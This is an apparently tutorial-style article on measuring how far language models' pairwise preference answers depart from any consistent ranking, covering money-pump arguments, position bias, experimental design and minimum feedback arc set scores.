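# Measuring incoherence in AI models' pairwise preference judgements

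## Pairwise choices, rankings and cycles

A pairwise choice is an answer to a question that asks which of two options the respondent prefers. Researchers ask language models many such questions, about jokes, moral dilemmas or the sizes of cities, and then try to combine the answers into a ranking, an order of all the options from best to worst. Sometimes no ranking fits, as when a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The incoherence of a set of answers is how far they are from fitting any ranking.

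Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give a real example of a cycle. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car will hit one of two people and the respondent chooses which. Over repeated questions, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No order of sacrifice can match all three choices, because whichever person is placed first, the model chose to sacrifice one of the others ahead of them.

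"Preference" here means only a pattern in choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a long dispute between behaviourists, who take preferences to be patterns of actual or possible choice, and mentalists, who take them to be states of mind that lie behind choices. Mentalists class machines with plants and institutions, as things that lack such states but may still behave as if they were choosing. Measuring coherence doesn't require settling this dispute. Chawla and colleagues mean only that a model behaves as if preference orderings generated its answers, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

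### Definitions and a five-option example

A preference relation records which options in a set the chooser prefers to which others. It is complete if, for every pair, the chooser either prefers one option or regards the two as equally good. Being unable to compare two options is different from regarding them as equally good, and makes the relation incomplete. The relation is transitive if, whenever the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, the chooser also prefers A to C. A complete, transitive relation with no ties is a ranking.

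Any ranking of a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher one. For the order A, B, C, the numbers 3, 2, 1 work, and so do 100, 7, 6, because only their order matters. No utility function can represent a cycle. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the numbers would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible because U(A) cannot be greater than itself.

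A model's pairwise choices can be drawn as a preference graph, in which each option is a point and an arrow runs from the preferred option to the other. If the model must choose one option from every pair, exactly one arrow joins every two points, and the graph is called a tournament. A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to its start. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (niplav, 2024) represents a consistent preference as a tournament without cycles. A tournament is intransitive exactly when it contains a cycle. If a model picks A over B and B over C but does not pick A over C, it must have picked C over A, which completes a cycle.

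Now take five options, A to E, which make ten pairs. Nine of the model's answers follow the order A, B, C, D, E. The tenth does not: asked about A and E, the model picks E. Written out, it picks

- A over B, C and D
- B over C, D and E
- C over D and E
- D over E
- E over A.

This one odd answer produces seven cycles. A path from A down to E can pass through one or more of B, C and D, and the arrow from E back to A completes the cycle. The shortest cycles have three options (such as A over B, B over E, E over A), and the longest includes all five. Reversing the arrow from E to A removes all seven. The smallest set of arrows whose removal or reversal eliminates every cycle is called the minimum feedback arc set. Blumer, Kumar, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) use its size to measure a judge's inconsistency in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*.

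The share of possible answer patterns that form a ranking shrinks quickly as options are added. Five options make ten pairs, which can be answered in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways, and only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of those are rankings. Ten options make 45 pairs, and about one in ten million of the possible patterns is a ranking, so a model whose 45 answers all fit one order is very unlikely to have answered at random.

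### Why anyone measures this

If the model's answers form a ranking, four of them (A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E) are enough to predict the other six. In the five-option example, the prediction for A and E is wrong, and there is no way to tell this from the four answers alone.

This failure matters more as people delegate more decisions to models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that delegating an allocation decision to a model also delegates authority to the preferences behind its choices, so anyone who delegates would want to know what those preferences are. Evaluations usually report a single ranking or score, but Chawla and colleagues object that such an aggregate can look stable while the individual answers, which are all that any user receives, conflict with each other. The failure also makes preferences harder to correct. A developer who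 wants a model to value E less has to know where E ranks now, and in the example E is both below D and above A.

niplav gives three reasons to expect more capable AI agents to be more coherent: developers may design them that way, competitors may exploit any inconsistencies, and the agents may modify themselves to stop wasting resources. Testing this forecast requires a coherence score that is comparable across models.

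### The money pump

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey sketched the classic version of the idea that competitors can exploit an agent's inconsistencies, and Donald Davidson and colleagues developed it in 1955. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a job offer. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers the salary only a little, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. A corrupt dean charges a $20 bribe for each of three swaps, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B to A. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

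None of these choices looks foolish on its own. The choice depends on rank when the salaries are $500 apart and on salary when they are $1,000 apart, and this switch is enough to create a cycle. The five-option example could arise in the same way, since A and E are at opposite ends of the order. An agent with those preferences that starts with A would pay to swap it for E, then pay again for D, C, B and finally A.

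The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two assumptions the argument needs: that the options can be combined with money, and that for each swap, whatever has gone before, the agent would pay some non-zero sum to make it. Foresight is a more serious obstacle to the argument. Suppose that only the last swap carries a fee and that the agent knows the whole sequence in advance. It can then reason backwards. At the last step it would pay to exchange B for A, so accepting B at the second step means ending up with A less the fee. It prefers C to that, so it stops at C and pays nothing.

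Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks this version, and rearranges the offers. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter first offers to let it pay a small fee to keep A and receive no further offers. If it refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses that too, C for A. The agent would take C at the last offer, so its real choice at the second is between B and C, and it would take B. Its real choice at the first is therefore between paying the fee to keep A and ending up with B. Because it prefers A to B, it will pay a small enough fee to keep A, which it already had.

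Gustafsson thinks the agent can't solve the problem by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer. When it is offered C, it prefers C to A, so keeping to the plan means choosing against its own preference. If adopting the plan changes that preference, the agent has escaped by giving up its cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show it should do.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have disputed both steps of the money pump argument, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. He adds that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, not other failures of transitivity. This second limitation matters little here, because in a tournament every failure of transitivity is a strict cycle. It matters more for language models that Gustafsson's conclusion concerns what rational preferences can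 look like. He says outright that it does not depend on whether anyone is likely to meet such a series of offers, so it does not predict that a model with cyclic answers will lose money. A model may pick E over A in a questionnaire and still decline to pay for the exchange.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often drawn a much larger conclusion, that sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). They argue that, according to "coherence theorems", an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They expect sufficiently advanced agents to avoid such strategies, and therefore to be expected-utility maximisers.

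One objection is that no theorem shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies. This is true of the theorems usually cited. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over gambles fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Completeness therefore needs a separate justification.

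A money pump works badly as an argument against incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent cannot compare an orange with an apple, or with an apple less a penny. It might trade the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the apple less a penny, which would leave it a penny worse off. But its preferences don't require either trade, and if it knows the offers in advance, it can avoid the loss by never taking something worse than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson agrees that this pump does not force the agent to make the trades. He still defends completeness by adding the principle that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Someone who rejects that principle can keep the incomplete preferences.

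Cycles are a narrower and clearer fault. The protective policy does not help the candidate in the dean's office. Having given up A for C, the candidate would have to refuse B because it is worse than A, despite preferring B to C, the contract in hand. The policy never requires an agent with incomplete but acyclic preferences to refuse an option it prefers to the one it holds. There is also a small theorem about cycles. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and it never loses money on a round trip. Then its prices cannot all be positive around a loop, because they would add up to a loss. Critics of the larger claim can accept this result, since it rules out cycles but does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The result also assumes completeness, because it requires the agent to have a price for every move.

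A forced choice makes the model pick even when it has no preference either way. For example, an agent might prefer a free apple to one that costs a penny, but be unable to compare either with an orange. If forced to choose, it might pick the orange over the free apple and the one-penny apple over the orange. Its answers would then form a cycle, even though its preferences contain none.

### Error, bad values and change

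Incoherence is different from error. Two of Chawla and colleagues' four tasks were factual, asking which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. A cycle on such questions means at least one answer is wrong, because the true quantities form an order. But answers can also be wrong without forming a cycle. A model that always picked the less populous city as the larger would rank all fifty cities without one. Questions of taste or morals have no answer key, so a cycle shows that the answers conflict but not which one to give up.

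Coherence does not show that a model's values are good. The ranking E, D, C, B, A is as coherent as A, B, C, D, E. A model that always chose whom to sacrifice according to the same prejudice would get a perfect coherence score.

A change in preferences over time can also look like incoherence. Suppose a model ranks the options A, B, C, D, E in January and answers nine of the ten questions. In June, after an update, it ranks them E, A, B, C, D and answers the tenth question, about A and E. Each ranking is coherent, but the pooled answers match the five-option example and contain its seven cycles. Gustafsson avoids this problem by holding the agent's preferences constant throughout the series of offers. An experimenter has to keep them constant too, by putting every question to one fixed version of the model under the same instructions.

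## From a model's answers to a preference graph

After fixing the model and its instructions, an experimenter still has to choose the options and the pairs, decide how often and in which order to ask about each pair, read the answers, and turn them into arrows in the graph. Any of these steps can hide cycles in the model's preferences or add cycles that aren't there.

### The options and the prompt

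The options can be anything that fits in a short text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 possible events, from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 200 fictional city names, but the list included one duplicate and two real cities, Rome and Athens. Such errors matter less than how widely the options differ in value, because models contradict themselves mostly on options that are close in value. A model will therefore look more coherent when comparing a holiday, a parking fine and an earthquake than when comparing three holidays.

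A typical forced-choice prompt looks like this:

> Which of these two cities would you rather visit?
> Option A: Athens
> Option B: Sparta
> Answer with only "A" or "B".

Option A always comes first here, so a model that favours the letter A gives the same answers as one that favours the first position. To separate the two effects, the experimenter has to vary letters and positions independently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested both and found no effect of the letters, but order effects of up to 23.3 percentage points for GPT-5-mini on yes/no questions. Mazeika and colleagues replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and the resulting utilities stayed closely correlated. Blumer and colleagues used no labels and told the model to reply with the name it had chosen.

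### Asking in both orders

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the experimenter asks about each pair once and always lists the options alphabetically, the answers form a perfect ranking that merely reproduces alphabetical order. If the experimenter shuffles the order within each pair instead, the same model appears to answer at random. An order swap, asking about the same pair once in each order, reveals the position bias because the model contradicts itself on every pair.

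In some early results, a bias towards one position may have made models look more coherent than they were. In *Aligning with Logic*, for example, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) built their graphs by asking about each pair with the earlier item first. When Mistral-7B compared summaries, 95% of the five-item graphs they sampled had no cycle, yet only 60% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped.

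Repeating a question in the same order does not reveal the effect of option order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical requests to the decision model Jev and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the second study, the average lean towards either position was only 0.3 percentage points, so flips towards the first position and flips towards the second must have largely cancelled out.

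A strong lean toward the first option is easier to spot. In experiments by Blumer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first 82% of the time. If the model picks the same name in both orders of a swap, it chooses the first-listed name once and the second-listed name once. To reach 82%, it must therefore have picked the first-listed name both times in at least 64% of swaps. With city names, it chose the first option only 51% of the time.

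The layout of the prompt can even determine which position a model favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Swapping the summaries' order changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after them, it picked the second in both orders for 26% and the first for 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the model favoured the summary next to the article.

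Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) also found clear position effects in *Language Model Council*, where 20 models judged responses to interpersonal conflicts. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped ranged from 23.5% for Qwen1.5-32B to 74.6% for Claude 3 Opus, with an average of 49.2%. Random verdicts would stay the same half the time, so a judge far below 50% was following position, not just guessing. The ten models that Liu and colleagues tested on summaries scored between 53% and 78%. Position effects persist in better models. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models judged paired research designs.

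A model that flips when the options are swapped may still have stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by picking a fixed letter when the format forces a choice. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging the two orders, which turns a fixed letter into a 50–50 split, also made the model's other choices easier to predict. This is weaker evidence than the car example, since removing a meaningless bias would also improve prediction. Zarei and colleagues likewise suspect that models fall back on position when two summaries are hard to tell apart, but the pairs on which their judges flipped were barely more similar than the rest (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure where 1 means identical).

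If the experimenter can see the probabilities behind the answers, averaging can recover a preference that a flip conceals. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and assume that position adds a constant b to the log-odds of the first option. Let s be the log-odds of choosing Athens over Sparta without any position effect. Then the log-odds of choosing the first option are

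- s + b when Athens comes first
- −s + b when Sparta comes first.

Half the difference between them is s, because b cancels. With s = 0.5 and b = 1, the model picks Athens 82% of the time when Athens is first and Sparta 62% of the time when Sparta is first, so its most likely answer depends on the order. The corrected probability of choosing Athens is 62%. The correction fails if the size of the position effect changes when the options swap places.

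### Repeating the question and reading the answer

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of answers went against the majority for their pair. Setting the temperature to zero cut this to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. It took 11 answers, on average, for the majority to match the 50-answer majority 95% of the time, but the less stable half of the pairs needed 15 answers to reach 90%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between repeats, so these figures may mix random error with position effects. Asking equally often in each order, and recording the order, separates the two.

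*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) combines a model's answers to the two orderings of each pair into one outcome, because counting them as independent observations would double the apparent sample size without adding any pairs.

Reading the answers can also go wrong. A program that looks for the first city in the reply will misread "Not Athens. Sparta." Taking the most probable first token (a word or piece of a word) avoids parsing, but in instruction-tuned models this token sometimes differs from the answer the model then writes. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) discusses this mismatch. Parsing failures can shrink a study. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) gave speech models a forced choice with prompts in 25 languages and kept only ten languages, because the others yielded too few readable answers. If a model rambles or refuses mostly on pairs it finds hard, discarding those replies will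 make it look more coherent than it is.

### Three ways to draw the arrows

Suppose the experimenter asks the model to choose between Athens and Sparta ten times, five in each order, and it picks Athens six times. Three common rules turn these answers into different graphs.

| Rule | Arrows for this pair | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arrow per answer | Six from Athens to Sparta, four back | The split and the number of answers | The order behind each answer |
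| Majority | One from Athens to Sparta | The more frequent choice | The margin, the number of answers and the order |
| Weighted by frequency | 0.6 from Athens to Sparta, 0.4 back | The split | The number of answers and the order |

With one arrow per answer, two opposite arrows form a cycle. This pair alone therefore forces four reversals, and order conflicts raise the reversal share. Pairs with more answers also have more influence. If the experimenter asked about Athens and Sparta 100 times and about every other pair ten times, that pair would have ten times the influence of any other.

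Majority rule produces the same arrow for a 6–4 split as for a 10–0 split. A model that flipped a coin each time would produce a split of 6–4 or wider in 75% of such experiments, so the arrow may be due to chance. A 5–5 split leaves no majority, so the experimenter needs a rule for ties. Weighted arrows show how close the split was, but they treat 6 out of 10 the same as 60 out of 100, even though 60 out of 100 is much stronger evidence of a preference.

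No version in the table shows whether the model picked Athens three times out of five in each order, or five times when Athens came first and once when it came second. The first pattern looks like a weak preference with noise and the second is mostly a position effect, so the experimenter needs to save the counts for each order before merging them.

Studies differ in how they turn answers into a graph. Mazeika and colleagues ask each prompt ten times and use frequencies pooled over both orders of the options. Blumer and colleagues draw one graph for each of 50 wordings, with an arrow for every answer, and one more graph from the majority answer across wordings. They take that majority separately for each order, so a pair can still have two opposite arrows.

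A stricter rule draws an arrow only when both orders give the same winner. Zarei and colleagues applied this rule to 800 triples of summaries. Depending on the judge and layout, only 117 to 365 triples had a consistent winner for all three pairs, and at most 1.7% of those contained a cycle. The judges' clear preferences were therefore almost always coherent, but this leaves open what happens on the other triples, where most of the conflicts were.

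### Which pairs to ask about

Comparing A with B, B with C, C with D and D with E connects all five options in four questions. These comparisons form a tree, meaning they connect the options without closing a loop, so the model's answers cannot form a cycle. A tree has n − 1 comparisons for n options, and each further comparison closes a loop and makes a cycle possible.

A full test has to include every pair of options, because leaving one out can hide an inconsistency. In the five-option example from the previous section, skipping the question about A and E would leave nine answers that fit a ranking perfectly. For n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each option is paired with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice.

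| Options | Pairs | Questions in both orders | Questions with five repeats per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 39,800 | 199,000 |

Sparse designs need far fewer comparisons. In their main experiment, Blumer and colleagues arranged 200 options in a random ring and compared only neighbours, which took 200 pairs. That was enough to find out, for example, whether models like names that start with a vowel. The same design would be nearly useless for finding cycles, because with one arrow per pair, the ring contains a cycle only if all 200 arrows point the same way round. For their consistency analysis, they used an older dataset that covered every pair.

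Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs, estimate the utilities, and then ask mainly about options that have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. This gives better utility estimates for the same number of questions. It also overrepresents the pairs on which models are most likely to contradict themselves, so the graph's raw inconsistency is not comparable with that of a graph built from every pair.

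Sorting algorithms need fewer questions because they assume that the answers are transitive. If the answers aren't transitive, the final ranking can depend on the starting order. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3-8B sort search results by comparing neighbours and swapping them. When they reversed the starting order, ranking quality fell from 65 to 42 on a 100-point scale.

Another shortcut is to sample triples of options at random and ask about all three pairs in each. This estimates the share of all triples that are cyclic, with a precision that depends on the sample size, not on the number of options. Liu and colleagues sample at most 1,000 sets of options. A sample of 1,000 puts the estimate within about 3 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time, or closer if cycles are rare.

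A sample of triples does not show how many answers the model would have to change to remove every cycle. In the five-option example, three of the ten triples are cyclic, but reversing one of the ten answers is enough. Sampling can also miss a serious conflict. Suppose a model ranks 100 options perfectly except that it picks the worst over the best. Only 98 of the 161,700 triples are then cyclic, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. Checking every triple would find the conflict, because any cycle in a full tournament implies at least one cyclic triple. If some pairs are missing, checking every complete triple can still miss a cycle. For example, if the model prefers A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but nobody asked about A and C or B and D, the cycle contains no complete triple.

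### Close and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual consistency scores give too much weight to close pairs. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades from 1 to 6. Six small models, two each from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families, judged pairs of texts in both orders. Brocai and Becker used the human ratings to measure how far apart the two texts in each pair were.

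Five of the six judges kept the same verdict after a swap in 57% to 78% of the closest quarter of pairs, and in 84% to 97% of the most distant quarter. On readability, for instance, GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 66% to 96%. The sixth judge, Gemma 3 4B, had lower rates, which rose from 9% to 46% on readability and from 19% to 53% on the essays.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. It gives each option a strength, and the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>), where a and b are the strengths of A and B. If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%, and if a is 3 higher than b, it is 95%. Flips on close pairs are therefore expected and tend to average out, while flips on distant pairs are a sign of real error.

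Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie when swapping the order flipped the verdict. Strict cycles then made up 0.0% of triples for every judge. In nearly all the intransitive triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. These cases made up between 4% and 29% of triples, and they can be reasonable, since two differences may each be too small to judge while their sum is not. The share of intransitive triples also had a correlation of 0.93 with the flip rate, so it added little information beyond the order swaps.

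They then asked which score would help someone choose a judge whose overall ranking matches the human one. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with how well the rankings matched (rank correlation 0.90). The correlations for intransitivity (−0.61) and overall consistency (0.56) were not statistically significant. On readability, 27% of Gemma 3 4B's triples were intransitive, compared with 11% of GPT-5.4 nano's, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (0.68 and 0.69).

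Twelve data points are too few to show that intransitivity is uninformative, and a correlation of −0.61 may well be real. The study shows that a judge can contradict itself often and still recover a good ranking, provided the contradictions involve options that are close together in quality. This is harder to apply to questions of taste, because there is no human ranking from which to measure the distances between options. Estimating them from the model's own answers is partly circular, since two options are estimated to be close when the answers about them conflict. An experimenter can reduce this problem by estimating the distances from one half of the answers and counting flips in the other.

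## The smallest number of choices to reverse

The simplest score for a preference graph is the smallest number of answers the model would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. This can be found by counting the answers that contradict each possible ranking and taking the lowest count.

In the five-option example, the ranking A, B, C, D, E contradicts only one answer, the choice of E over A. Moving E to the top removes that conflict but creates three others, because the model picked B, C and D over E. No ranking fits all ten answers, because they contain a cycle, so the smallest number of choices to reverse is 1. Dividing this by the ten comparisons gives a reversal share of 1/10.

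In symbols, let m be the number of arrows and b(R) the number that contradict the ranking R. Then

reversal share = min b(R) / m,

where the minimum runs over every possible ranking. The share cannot exceed 1/2. Every arrow contradicts either R or the reverse of R, so the two counts add up to m, and the smaller one is at most m/2.

### One score with several names

The lowest count is also the size of the minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) gives the argument in both directions. If you remove every arrow that contradicts a ranking, the remaining arrows all point down the ranking and cannot form a cycle. Conversely, if removing a set of arrows leaves no cycles, the remaining arrows fit at least one ranking. Every arrow that contradicts this ranking must be in the removed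 set, so that set cannot be smaller than the lowest count.

Geladaris, Lionakis and Tollis (2022) point out in *Computing a Feedback Arc Set Using PageRank* that removing arrows and reversing them do not always have the same effect. In the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, removing all three arrows breaks the cycle, but reversing all three only makes it run the other way. If the set is the smallest whose removal breaks every cycle, reversing it also breaks every cycle, because every arrow then points from a higher to a lower option in a single ranking.

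Mathematicians who study tournaments call the score the Slater index. *Indecomposable tournaments with minimum Slater index* (Belkhechine, Ben Salha and Romdhane, 2026) defines it as the minimum number of arrows to reverse to make the tournament a total order, and calls a ranking that achieves it a Slater ranking. Computer scientists also look for the maximum acyclic subgraph, the largest set of arrows that can all fit one ranking, which has nine arrows in the example. An exact solution to either problem solves the other, but a good approximation to one can be a bad approximation to the other. In the example, a ranking that fits eight of the ten answers falls only 11% short of the best possible fit but needs twice the minimum number of reversals.

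If the answers come from a single ranking but some are slips, the score can be lower than the number of slips. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D, E and the model's only slip is to pick D over C. All ten answers then fit the ranking A, B, D, C, E, so the score is 0. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which uses the minimum feedback arc set to filter noisy AI judgements, explains why slips on distant pairs are easier to detect. A wrong answer about two options forms a three-option cycle with each option ranked between them, as long as the other two answers in the cycle are right. If each answer is independently right with probability p, each option in between produces such a cycle with probability p². A slip on A and E can therefore form up to three such cycles, while a slip on C and D can't form any because no option ranks between them.

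### Edit distance

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* measures incoherence by edit distance, the smallest number of arrows one has to remove or add to turn the graph into a complete ranking. Reversing an arrow takes two edits, removing it and adding the opposite one, so the five-option example, which needs one reversal, has an edit distance of 2. The measure also applies to graphs that are not tournaments, where each missing arrow counts as one edit.

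*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier post by niplav, computes the distance by brute force. It draws the full graph of every ranking, counts how many arrows differ from the model's graph, and keeps the rankings with the lowest count. The later post adds a second method, which works in steps.

1. Delete any arrow that runs from an option to itself.
2. Find every minimum feedback arc set. For each one, make a copy of the graph and remove that set from it.
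3. For each copy, list every ranking that fits the remaining arrows. To build one, repeatedly place next an option that no unplaced option beats.

niplav proves in four lemmas that the two methods always return the same rankings. The core of the proof is a count. Suppose the graph has e arrows after the first step. A complete ranking of n options has N = n(n − 1)/2 arrows. To turn one into the other, remove r arrows and add a. Then e − r + a = N, so a = N − e + r, and the distance is

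r + a = N − e + 2r.

N and e are the same for every ranking, so the nearest rankings are those with the smallest r. The r removed arrows are exactly those that contradict the ranking, so the smallest possible r is the size of a minimum feedback arc set. The nearest rankings are therefore those reached by removing a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the gaps, and the stepwise method lists them all. In a tournament e equals N, so the distance is 2r, twice the number of reversals.

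niplav asks whether adding a preference changes an agent more or less than removing one, and a commenter on the earlier post suggested charging 1.5 times as much for a removal. The same count answers part of this question. With that charge the distance becomes 1.5r + a = N − e + 2.5r, which is still lowest when r is lowest. Changing the relative prices of removals and additions alters the score but leaves the nearest rankings the same.

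### Weighing the arrows

Suppose an experimenter asks about three pairs ten times each. The model picks A over B all ten times, B over C all ten times, and C over A six times. The majority arrows form a cycle, and reversing any one of them breaks it, so three rankings tie with one reversal each. Counting individual answers separates them:

| Ranking | Answers it contradicts | Share of 30 |
|---|---|---|
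| A, B, C | 6 (C over A) | 20% |
| B, C, A | 14 (ten A over B, four A over C) | 47% |
| C, A, B | 14 (ten B over C, four A over C) | 47% |

The weighted count comes from voting theory, where it is called the Kemeny score. Each voter submits a ranking, and the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) notes that the Kemeny and Slater rules coincide on a tournament whose arrows all have weight 1.

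Madarasi splits the Kemeny score of a ranking into two parts. Whichever way the ranking orders a pair, it contradicts at least the smaller of the two counts for that pair. If it goes against the majority, it also contradicts the margin, the difference between the larger count and the smaller. So

Kemeny score = sum of the smaller counts + sum of the margins of the majorities it goes against.

In the example, the smaller counts are 0, 0 and 4, so every ranking contradicts at least four answers. The ranking A, B, C adds a margin of 2, and each of the others adds a margin of 10. The first part of the formula reflects how much the model contradicts itself on single pairs, and the second reflects how much its majority choices contradict each other. Madarasi writes about voters with complete rankings, but the proof treats each pair separately, so it also holds for repeated pairwise answers.

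### What order swaps do to the share

An order swap is the simplest case of repeated answers. Suppose an experimenter asks about each of P pairs twice, once in each order, and draws an arrow for every answer, 2P in all. The two answers conflict on a fraction q of the pairs. Each of these pairs has one arrow in each direction, and every ranking contradicts exactly one of them, so these pairs produce qP contradictions.

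On the remaining (1 − q)P pairs the two arrows agree, so a ranking contradicts both or neither. If the best ranking goes against a fraction s of these pairs, it contradicts 2s(1 − q)P of their arrows. Adding the two totals and dividing by 2P gives

reversal share = q/2 + (1 − q)s.

If a model always picks the first option, q is 1 and the share of choices to reverse is 50%, the highest possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name in both orders in at least 64% of swaps. If it did so at the same rate across all pairs of names, its share would be at least 32%, even if all its other answers fit one ranking.

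Two models can have the same share for different reasons. Suppose one changes its answer on 40% of pairs when the order is swapped but is otherwise consistent. Its share is 20%. Another never changes its answer when the order is swapped, but the ranking that best fits its answers contradicts them on 20% of pairs, so its share is also 20%. Averaging over the two orders might reveal a consistent ranking behind the first model's answers, but it would not help with the second. An experimenter should therefore report q and s as well as the combined share.

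A low s can be misleading when q is high, because pairs with conflicting answers aren't part of any cycle that counts towards s. Suppose that in the five-option example the model picks E over A only when E comes first. The pair A and E then has one arrow each way, and the other nine pairs fit a ranking. In this case q is 0.1, s is 0 and the share is 5%, half what it was when the model picked E in both orders.

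### What to divide by

With five options, a reversal share of 1/10 is close to what chance would produce. Of the 1,024 possible answer patterns, 120 need no reversals, 480 need one, 400 need two and 24 need three. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would average 1.32 reversals, and it would have a reversal share of 1/10 or lower 59% of the time.

Chance and the worst case both depend on the number of options:

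| Options | Comparisons | Average reversals with coin flips | Most reversals any tournament needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 (8%) | 1 (33%) |
| 4 | 6 | 0.63 (10%) | 1 (17%) |
| 5 | 10 | 1.32 (13%) | 3 (30%) |

For the same set of answers about five options, dividing the smallest number of reversals by the number of comparisons gives a score of 0.10, dividing by the worst case gives 0.33, and dividing by the average for coin-flip answers gives 0.76. On the last scale, 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means no better than chance.

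Scoring a model against the worst case is awkward. With four options, no tournament needs more than one reversal, so a model with a single odd answer can get the worst possible score. The worst cases are also hard to compute. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Minimal number of arcs whose reversal yields a transitive tournament* lists them only up to 13 options. With 10 options, a tournament can need as many as 15 of its 45 choices reversed, and with 13 options, as many as 28 of 78.

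As the number of options, n, grows, the share of arrows that must be reversed in the worst case approaches half. *Dominant tournament families* (2020) cites a proof by Joel Spencer that every tournament needs fewer than half its arrows reversed, by a margin that grows like n<sup>3/2</sup>. The number of arrows, m, grows like n², so the margin is a shrinking share of them. Random tournaments, in which a coin flip sets each arrow, approach the same limit. *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs* (2024) restates a result by de la Vega that the probability that a random tournament needs at least m/2 − 1.73n<sup>3/2</sup> reversals approaches 1 as n grows.

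De la Vega's bound is loose for experiments of a realistic size. With 100 options, it comes to only 15% of the arrows. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound. The chance that any one ranking contradicts 30% or fewer of 4,950 coin flips is below e<sup>−396</sup>. There are 100! rankings, or about e<sup>364</sup>, so the chance that at least one of them contradicts so few is less than one in ten trillion. If the best ranking of 100 options contradicts only 10% of the choices, that is therefore overwhelming evidence against coin-flipping, although the same share would be unremarkable with five options.

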